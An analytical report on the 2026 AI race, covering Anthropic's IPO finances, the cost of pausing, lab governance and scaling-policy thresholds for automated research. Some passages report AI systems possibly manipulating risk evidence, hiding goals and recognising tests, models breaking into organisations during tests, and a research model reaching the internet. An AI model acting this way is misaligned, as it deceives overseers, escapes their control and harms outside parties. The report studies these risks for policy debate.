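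Some companies would move fast even without rivals. In *Racing to Ruin*, a monopolist keeps developing until the added danger outweighs the added profit, and two competing firms never stop earlier than that. A race can therefore explain only the development that continues past the point where a monopolist would stop. A founder who expects AI to cure diseases, or who wants to be the person who builds it, may be willing to go very far without any competition. Such a founder can still blame competitors, as could a leader who truly wanted to slow down, so outsiders can't distinguish the two by this explanation. The best evidence would be how a laboratory behaves when its rivals slow down, and the pauses of 2026 offer a few imperfect cases.

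Differences in belief can also start a race that most of the participants don't want. Suppose laboratory A thinks each racer brings a 20% danger and laboratory B thinks 40%. By its own estimate, A does better by racing, whatever B does. B would join a slowdown, but it expects A to race, and in that case B's expected payoff is 18 if it races too and 12 if it holds back. A's low estimate of the danger therefore leads both to race. B would hold back alone only if it put the danger above 60%. Adding laboratories makes it more likely that at least one of them puts the danger as low as A does.

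*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes an extreme case, a "suicide region" in which firms invest as fast as possible even though they expect to end up worse off. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect their decision. This makes sense if a company thinks the disaster is equally likely whoever builds the system, because its restraint would then protect nobody, but it makes less sense if the company's own internal models are a large part of the danger.

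Finally, the researchers, chief executives and investors behind a single laboratory stand to gain different amounts from winning, and they disagree about the danger. Many employees signed July's call to pace automated development, while their companies kept going. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm counts only its own lost profits in a disaster, and they note that restraint would be easier if firms cared about the harm to everyone else. Many people inside these companies do care, but they don't all have a say in how fast the company goes. A chief executive who wanted to slow down would also have to persuade the investors who pay for the chips.

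## What slowing down would cost a laboratory

A laboratory reserves its chips years ahead and still has to pay for them if it slows down. It needs far more revenue later to cover the bill, and customers who can easily switch may not pay that much for a model that has fallen behind. Anthropic's finances show how closely paying for chips depends on keeping those customers. Outsiders know much more about its costs and income than about OpenAI's, because Anthropic had to disclose them when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, while OpenAI is still private.

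### From chips to revenue

By November, Anthropic had signed contracts committing it to spend about $900 billion on computing over the coming years, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026). Its computing costs for the first half of 2026 were nearly $9 billion, according to *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (Khaleej Times, 2026), so the $70 billion is about four times the recent annual rate.

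Anthropic could escape some of its spending commitments. In October Reuters counted at least $518 billion of them over ten years. Anthropic has to pay about 80% of that even if it doesn't use all the capacity, according to a Bulgarian summary of the report, 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*. That is about $414 billion, close to the $417 billion in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Higher totals include contracts that Anthropic can cancel. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, report up to $807 billion, including a deal with SpaceX that Anthropic can end from 2027 with 90 days' notice. That deal will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

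Spread evenly over ten years, $900 billion is $90 billion a year. Anthropic's run rate (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $81 billion at the end of October. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that the company needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending. Revenue might grow that much, since the run rate rose by $10 billion in October alone and at that pace would pass $190 billion by the autumn of 2027. But Anthropic has promised the money before anyone knows whether the growth will continue.

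Some of the main figures are much more reliable than others:

| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts, audited |
| Anthropic's revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Interim accounts |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Stated by the company |
| Anthropic's run rate, 31 October | $81 billion a year | Stated by the company |
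| Anthropic's revenue in 2028 | $190–200 billion | Projection, from unnamed sources |
| OpenAI's recurring revenue, late September | Near $70 billion a year | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic's market value, first day of trading | $1.3 trillion | Closing share price |
| Valuation OpenAI was seeking, late September | About $1.4 trillion | Press report |

The 2025 figure, in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, is the most reliable because auditors must check the annual accounts in an American prospectus but not necessarily the interim ones. The 2028 projection comes from a Reuters report listed in CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO*.

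OpenAI's numbers are the least reliable. Axios reported the $70 billion in September, but reports from mid-August had put the figure at just over $40 billion. Few companies of any size have grown that fast in seven weeks, so the reports may not have measured the same thing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues aren't directly comparable either. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts revenue gross, which makes its figures look larger than those of companies that count it net. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, for example, a gross figure includes Amazon's cut. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came through Amazon and Google.

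Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.1 trillion, not $1.3 trillion. With stock options and similar claims included, the valuation was $1.5 trillion. The price rose to $97.17 by the end of the first day of trading, HeadTopics' *Anthropic Closes First Trading Day at $97.17, 17% Above IPO Price* reported. Including a private sale of $26 billion in shares, Anthropic raised $107.3 billion, which left it with about $232 billion in cash and short-term investments. OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion in September, according to Bloomberg.

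### How quickly customers move on

The lead in AI rarely lasts. Epoch AI found that the leader on its capability index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Customers also move to new models quickly. Yeni Şafak reported that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Many of those customers were just replacing an older Claude with a newer one, so the figure doesn't prove that customers would leave if Anthropic released nothing for six months. But many customers have no long-term contract and could leave, and five customers brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

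The summer of 2026 gives a rough idea of how much growth a laboratory loses when its models are weaker than its competitors'. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter mostly to the relative quality of its models, since people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Quarterly growth fell from about 145% to 47%. The change in dollars was much smaller, because revenue rose by $6.9 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third. The models may not be the only cause, as OpenAI had also cut its prices fivefold in July and some people blame a seasonal dip. Growth picked up again in October, the month after Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The company seems to have lost a few months of faster growth while keeping the revenue it already had.

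### Two weeks and three months

Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a model that would rank first on the index, but it stops all development while its rivals continue. It keeps selling its existing models. Any estimate of how much it loses depends on three assumptions.

- A rival is equally likely to overtake in any week, at a rate that makes the median stay at the top seven weeks. The chance that nobody has beaten the delayed model after *w* weeks is then 2^(−*w*/7).
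- Open models, which anyone can download, keep improving at their present pace. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that they trail closed models by about four months.
- Without a pause, the run rate would go on rising by $10 billion a month, as it did in October. The pause stops that growth for as long as it lasts, and no customers leave.

| | Two-week pause | Three-month pause |
|---|---|---|
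| Chance that a rival has already beaten the delayed model | 18% | 72% |
| Remaining lead over open models | 3.5 months | 1 month |
| Revenue lost in the year after the pause begins | About $5 billion | About $26 billion |
| Share of that year's expected revenue | 3% | 19% |
| Computing bills that fall due during the pause | $2.7 billion | $17.5 billion |

If Anthropic paused for two weeks, it would most likely still take the lead when it resumed, and it would lose revenue equal to only about 2% of its cash. A three-month pause would probably keep it from taking the lead. Customers would also have less reason to pay for Claude if a free model were only a month behind. Cancelling the SpaceX contract wouldn't help pay for a three-month pause, because the notice period is also three months.

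The revenue estimates could be wrong in either direction. They are probably too high for the first few months, because customers would not notice a pause in research until the next model was late, and existing customers have been increasing their use of Claude anyway. They would be too low if customers left, since losing a tenth of current revenue would cost another $8 billion a year. The estimates of position also depend heavily on the first assumption. If the lead changed hands exactly every seven weeks, a two-week delay would never make a laboratory miss its turn, while a three-month delay always would. None of the figures includes compounding, which might make a lead more valuable once AI does most of the research.

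Anthropic could survive a three-month pause, because even the estimated $26 billion in lost revenue is only about a ninth of its cash. Its shareholders might suffer much more, because the share price depends on years of expected growth. Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, amid slower growth and falling prices for AI. That drop is about 19 times the estimated revenue loss from a three-month pause. A fall in the share price wouldn't reduce Anthropic's cash, but it would make raising money harder and erase much of its employees' wealth.

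A laboratory that pauses loses position mostly because its rivals continue. If every leading laboratory paused for the same three months, the delayed model would still rank first when released, but its lead over open models would shrink to about a month unless the developers of open models paused too.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't take similar ones, as Yeni Şafak reported. Mowshowitz interprets the document to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. He also calls recursive self-improvement Anthropic's "core business plan" and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without such self-improvement. If he is right, a pause in automated research would disrupt what investors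 are paying for.

Anthropic warns that, under the same plan, self-improving models could give their successors flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

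These warnings are poor evidence of what Anthropic will do. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders can't later complain that they weren't warned. The description of the plan deserves more weight, because investors can sue a company that misleads them about its business. But the phrase "core business plan" comes from Mowshowitz, a critic who wants more caution.

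### Who could decide to slow down

Anthropic's managers have unusual freedom to act against shareholders' financial interests because the company is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance those interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company also warned investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for that purpose. A three-month pause for safety could therefore be lawful even if it plainly lost money. But the law doesn't require a pause, and managers who went faster could argue that beating a less careful rival also served humanity.

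Public shareholders could not easily stop a pause. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses a majority of the board, and its trustees have no financial stake in its special share.

The trust would find it much harder to impose a pause on unwilling founders. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three of the board's seven directors and shareholders elect another three, with the founders holding the majority of shareholder votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but a committee that the founders are likely to control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. Somebody the founders had approved could therefore cast the deciding vote in a dispute over speed. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly,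 and Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

At the offer price, about 5,300 of those employees held shares and options worth some $232 billion, or $44 million each on average. Each co-founder owns between 241 and 245 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, worth more than $23 billion at the first day's closing price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their personal motive for speed but doesn't remove it, since a high share price also means more money for the charities they want to fund.

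OpenAI's experience shows that legal control may do little against this kind of pressure. In 2023 its directors had no duty to increase profits, and they used that freedom to fire Sam Altman. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity, got him reinstated in five days. Two of the three directors who had fired him resigned. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not run the company against the opposition of its staff and funders. If Anthropic's founders themselves chose to slow down, they would start from a stronger position, with ample cash and the votes to keep their jobs.

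### Laboratories with other income

Computing bills are probably not the main reason for speed, because Google and Meta keep building stronger models even though these bills should put less pressure on them than on Anthropic. Both can pay for AI with advertising profits, and Google also has a cloud business, while Anthropic gets nearly all its revenue from AI. Google and Meta still need some outside money. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and Meta has been looking for new funding too. They may also be racing to protect their existing businesses, since a better chatbot could take customers from Google's search engine. That motive would still be financial, but neither a pause in Anthropic's contracts nor a gift of $100 billion would weaken it.

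Laboratories have also given up sales. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns while it was trying to raise money. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release in April, though its revenue still more than doubled that quarter. Neither decision necessarily slowed internal research. AISI had results from GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, so OpenAI had kept developing the series after shelving GPT-6.1.

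A laboratory loses sales when it delays a release, but it can withhold a model from its own researchers for two weeks without losing customers. On the estimate above, it would probably also keep its place among competitors. Money explains frequent releases well, along with much of the reluctance to stop for three months while competitors continue. It explains very little of the reluctance to take short breaks in automated research, which Anthropic could pay for with cash it already has.

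## The reasons laboratories give, and what their safety rules say about rivals

Executives defend their speed by arguing that a careful company should be in front, that AI will help to make AI safe, or that people will die if progress is delayed. They seldom cite their computing bills. A few think the danger is exaggerated. The laboratories have published safety rules, which show more precisely than interviews do when a company has promised to slow down and when it has exempted itself because of its competitors.

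### A careful company in front

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who ...", and so building it is not like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. Many companies can build powerful AI, he argues, so one of them probably will, whether or not Anthropic takes part. Whoever builds it decides how carefully to train a model, how to test the safeguards against misuse, and whether to hold the model back when something looks wrong.

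Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its main safety framework, explains why the company doesn't stop. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

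The argument works only if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and its presence doesn't make everyone hurry too much. Nobody has measured how much its care lowers the risk or how much the added competition raises it. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if a careless company wins the race and 10% if a careful one does. If a careful company joins and has an even chance of winning, the overall chance of disaster falls from 20% to 15%. But if the extra competition makes both companies skip precautions and raises each one's risk by a third, the overall chance is 20% again.

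Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. In a statement that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, he wrote that the company's staff understand the danger well but are trapped by the reasoning that they must build the technology themselves because nobody else will act responsibly. He called this an arrogant gamble for a private company, and said it required extraordinary confidence that no better course exists. He thought an agreement between American laboratories would be better, and that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in had made one more feasible.

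Any laboratory can reason this way about the others. Amodei left OpenAI over disagreements about its direction and approach to safety, then helped build Anthropic, its strongest competitor.

Anthropic's conduct partly fits the argument. It held Claude Mythos back from February to June 2026, which a company that cared only about winning would not have done. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's later estimate that the delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

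Another of Anthropic's statements is harder to reconcile with that decision. According to Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, Anthropic commented after the White House Accord in September that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz reproduces Calvin's list of complaints, which includes the comment, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If the comment were literally true, Anthropic could never give up first place to make a model safer. A weaker version is easier to defend, since a company years behind can't study the problems of the most advanced models. But the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei's own essay, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

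### Automated research on safety

AI systems that speed up work on capability can also speed up work on safety, and only a company with the best models can test safety methods on them. The strongest evidence that AI can speed up safety work is Anthropic's experiment in which Claude agents far outperformed two human researchers on a safety problem. But those agents had a score to aim for, which much of safety research lacks.

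Even a large speed-up in safety research might leave the world no safer if capability research speeds up equally. If AI doubled the pace of both, each new model would have the same amount of safety work behind it but would arrive in half the time, so legislatures and cyber defenders would have half as long to prepare. Safety research would advance relative to capability research only if AI sped it up more, or if the company moved people and chips to it from capability work. The first seems unlikely for now, because AI does best at tasks whose results a computer can check, and these seem more common in capability research.

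Anthropic raises a more serious objection in its own policy. By the time AI has largely automated research, it might also be doing much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments and be good at deception. Anthropic therefore wants assessors to consider that AI systems may have manipulated much of the key evidence. A laboratory can answer that it doesn't have to trust an automated researcher if it can test the results independently. Such testing works for a bug fix or a better monitoring tool, but it works less well for finding out whether a model has hidden goals, because the model may recognise the test.

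According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in work meant to make later models more capable, but lets safety researchers use it at once. METR recorded three unreleased models finishing between July and October, roughly one every six weeks. At that rate, safety researchers would have the newest model to themselves for about a third of the time, while capabilities researchers kept using the previous one. Anthropic decides which projects count as safety, and some could count as either safety or capabilities work. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also more useful for building its successor.

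UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capability to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others. That is a small part of a company with over 5,000 employees. The division of computing power between safety and capability would be more informative, but Anthropic dropped METR's planned check on it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether safety research is catching up with capability or falling further behind.

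### What a delay would cost

Amodei began his career as a biologist and moved into AI because he expected it to speed up medicine. The prospect of saving lives is the moral argument for moving quickly. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in a hundred, reaching that point three months later would mean about 150,000 more deaths.

An accident with AI could kill many more people. With about eight billion people in the world, a three-month delay is worth it on a simple count of lives if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 53,000. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the delay has to lower the chance by more than about one in 1,100. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Somebody who agrees with him should accept quite long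 delays if they reduce the danger even slightly.

The best reply is that a delay might not reduce the danger. If one company waits and a less careful one takes the lead, people wait longer for cures and may also face more danger. This repeats the argument for having a careful company in the lead, and it is much weaker if every company waits.

Doctors and biologists would also keep existing models during a pause in automated research. The pause would delay the next generation, whose medical discoveries would still need clinical trials. Amodei seems to accept this. He gives the benefits as a reason to build AI, but also wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successors.

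### Doubts about the danger

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express. A slowdown would make it less urgent to buy Nvidia's chips, which is a reason to examine Huang's view closely but doesn't make him wrong. The strongest argument for his side is that shortages of chips and ideas may slow automated research, and that people take a long time to adopt new technology. METR tentatively found that no such shortage is imminent, but its finding covers only Anthropic.

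Another objection is that regulation may do more harm than the dangers it is meant to prevent. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, wrote that Amodei had spent pages on how to make AI behave but none on how to restrain officials, although his plan would give them a kill switch. That concern is reasonable after the White House imposed export controls in June on disputed grounds. It is a reason for any such law to provide for courts and appeals, as the FRONTIER Act does. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules and use them to keep competitors out. This complaint is weaker if the rules apply only to the largest developers, since newcomers would be exempt.

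The laboratories that endorsed a slowdown can't easily claim there is nothing to fear, but Google's conduct shows how little the endorsement commits a company to. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google has released four Gemini 4 models since the middle of October. A company can support a joint slowdown and race until one exists without contradicting itself, but this position also allows it to race indefinitely.

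### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it reached a dangerous level of capability before it had adequate safeguards, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The promise did not depend on what anyone else did, and the idea remained through several revisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough below the relevant thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

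Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee argues that the company could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

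The defence is a fair reading of the old documents. It also explains the anger, because a promise to stop matters most when the company wants to continue.

The version in force since July contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those it has concluded cross its threshold for automated AI research:

| Situation | What Anthropic would need to know | What it promises |
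|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every rival is careful | Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
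| One rival has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is significantly better and that Anthropic could afford it | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table omits the situation Anthropic is most likely in, where it has close rivals and at least one of them is careless or secretive. Anthropic has promised no delay in that case. It is like a hunter in the stag hunt who commits to staying at his post only if he can see that all the others are at theirs. A single laboratory that hides its safety record can therefore release Anthropic from its commitment to delay. Anthropic's own secrecy has a similar effect on others, since a competitor with an identical policy would struggle to find strong evidence about Anthropic in METR's heavily redacted assessment.

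The promise to delay when ahead also lasts only as long as the lead, so a three-month lead over a rival moving at the same speed allows a delay of at most three months. Anthropic added in April that it might pause in other circumstances. In the current text, it says it "would strongly consider" doing so, which leaves a pause possible but not required.

OpenAI and Google had already written similar conditions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 that it might adopt the framework's measures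 only if other organisations adopted similar ones, and it had more discretion than OpenAI because it set no such tests.

### Where the thresholds lie

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has two alternative parts. The company can meet it with models able to replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. It can also meet it through "dramatic acceleration", which requires all of the following:

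- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. The comparison is with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations in those conditions.
- Automation has plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

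In Anthropic's example of a doubling, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the company would make two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity is much easier and doesn't count by itself.

In July Anthropic settled how its threshold applies if other sources of progress slow down. Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year on some index, and would now gain only 5 without AI's help but still gain 10 with it. AI has doubled the pace, but the company has not met its threshold because the overall rate is unchanged. Anthropic reasons that progress might then stay steady instead of exploding. That is a sensible definition of the onset of recursive self-improvement, but it would miss the separate danger that a laboratory depends on AI for half its progress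 and can no longer check the work.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind set other thresholds in their 2025 frameworks. OpenAI's upper threshold was full automation of AI research, shown either by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Its lower threshold, AI that helped as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, required only stronger security. Google DeepMind set one level for AI that had substantially accelerated AI progress and another for AI that could do the work of any Google team improving AI, at comparable cost. Both levels called for tighter security, and at both Google extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use.

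A laboratory moving twice as fast would reach Anthropic's threshold and probably Google's lower one, but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold test. OpenAI's threshold is the hardest to reach, and it also carries the firmest consequence.

### The dispute of November 2026

Anthropic's position on its own threshold changed within days:

| Date | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Research is faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
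| Early November | First amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review | July's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |
| 6 November | Ajeya Cotra | Anthropic appears to have crossed the main threshold already |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | That model has not met the threshold, though the judgement is uncertain |
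| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold |

Cotra based her reading on METR's assessment, in which some estimates of the speed-up are below 2 and some are above. But the definition lets Anthropic act on the rate it expects as well as the rate it has observed, so it didn't need to wait until it measured a speed-up of exactly 2.

Anthropic used that wording. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the amendment of 10 November, in which the company said its determination rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that the system card and the amendment can both be true, because the system card covers a single released model and the amendment covers the direction of the company's research.

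Several duties in the policy begin only once there is a highly capable model. Anthropic has declared that its rate of progress meets the threshold but hasn't named a model that does, so on a strict reading those duties haven't started. The promise to delay when ahead also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the company could hardly deny that this part of the condition is close to being met. The promise still wouldn't apply, because it requires Anthropic to have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, and OpenAI and Google are both working on automated research.

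### What the policy requires now

Nothing in Anthropic's policy makes it stop when it meets the threshold. Its plan as a company is to:

- pursue ambitious and possibly unconventional research on security, aimed at the world's best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from Anthropic's published principles;
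- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining what happens inside them;
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outside participants in its bug bounty programme;
- report on all of this, with a review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

These measures would be useful, and the logs could help catch a model that hides its actions. The standard Anthropic recommends for the whole industry is much harder to meet. Under it, a developer should be able to make a strong case that neither state-backed groups nor its own insiders, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. It should also be able to show that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic says it can't guarantee this level of safety alone.

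Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its responsible scaling officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies the officer as Sam McCandlish. Both men are co-founders with very large shareholdings.

Anthropic's founders face one significant check. If the company concludes that the AI industry is imposing a high level of risk, and relies heavily on the argument that others would impose it anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, can therefore veto a report that relies on the most obvious excuse for racing. They have this veto only if the founders' argument openly relies on competitors, and the board can change the policy after consulting the trust,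 without needing its approval.

The next report is due by February, at most six months after August's. If it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk, Anthropic must commission a full external review. The reviewers would see everything except what the company has to withhold for legal reasons, and Anthropic would ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. The review could settle some of the dispute, but only after another winter of research.

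Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the company did this to improve security and alignment, not in response to an incident. In line with the security aim, it has also trained sensitive models on isolated clusters of computers and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

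Meeting the threshold probably didn't cause the delay. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had disclosed a postponement of "more than a month" in its prospectus of 26 October, two weeks before the company declared the threshold met. The policy didn't require the postponement then, and it would not clearly require one now. Anthropic's managers therefore took the company's largest recent precaution on their own judgement, and they could reverse it without breaking a rule.

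### Critics inside and outside

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and co-founders of Hugging Face and xAI. The critics accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win the trust of investors, employees and the public while abandoning its commitments.

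Their complaint that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause is accurate. Their complaint about recursive self-improvement is partly a dispute over words. Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps to build the next. Amodei now calls full self-improvement, with no human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". The two positions are compatible only if Anthropic stops somewhere short of full self-improvement, and its policy doesn't specify where. Mowshowitz also thinks that, in its prospectus for investors, Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

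The Center for AI Safety also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York that it appeared to support. Anthropic had already faced a related charge over the federal bill it drafted, which would have overridden some state laws. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that any override should be narrow and that the company would revise the wording. He explained that some members of Congress would not pass a law without an override. Mowshowitz considered the draft far too weak to justify one.

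Some signatories want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up, so the statement is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of support for any policy. At least one signatory helped found a competitor.

Amodei gave his fullest answer to this kind of criticism in an October reply to Calvin, who had listed Anthropic's computing deals, its automation of research and its weaker safety policy. Amodei countered with the company's support for California's SB 53, its strict filters on biology questions, the delay to Mythos, its clash with the Pentagon and its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic lost a great deal through these actions, though he thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases. The company accepts real losses over particular products and customers, but it has kept building up the means to automate research.

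Calvin's list includes Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework", which he says contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Anthropic confirms in its policy that it handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. If regulators can enforce only this framework, the company's stricter promises about internal research have little legal force.

By late November some critics were accusing Anthropic of "Handoverism", a plan to hand power over to superintelligent AI. Amodei replied at length on social media. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, disagrees with the accusation because he doesn't think Anthropic has a plan. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, had said something similar in September, at least about making superintelligence safe.

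Coxon reported that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but voice their fears in private. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger, while his colleagues at Anthropic had absorbed it and carried on. He had worked at both companies, but he was describing thousands of people from his own experience, just as he was leaving.

Anthropic gives dissenting employees some protection. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns. It also counts on employees who have read the full risk report to object if the public version misleads. Full reports used to go to all staff with regular clearance, but since July the policy has guaranteed them to only 200 people.

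## What happened when laboratories paused, and what a joint slowdown would need

Laboratories can slow down, and several did in 2026. OpenAI interrupted its training twice, Anthropic postponed the start of its next model, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held back products. The companies' own managers made each of these decisions. The US government imposed the only other halt, through export controls in June, and it applied to models already on sale.

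### The pauses and delays of 2026

| Laboratory and date | Trigger | What stopped | What went on | Length | Rivals meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Claude Mythos's skill at hacking | General release of Mythos | Work on other models | About four months | Meta launched Muse Spark |
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face break-in | Reinforcement learning for models near release; its largest planned run | Preparations to release GPT-6 Astra | Two weeks; the large run waited until 28 August | DeepSeek released a test model |
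| Anthropic, August | Apparently its models' break-ins at three organisations during tests | External hacking tests; riskier training environments | Other training; release of Claude Fable 5.1 | Several weeks | OpenAI had partly paused too |
| Meta, by mid-September | Safety and security concerns | Launch of a Muse model | — | — | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Security testing | 11 days | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5; Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
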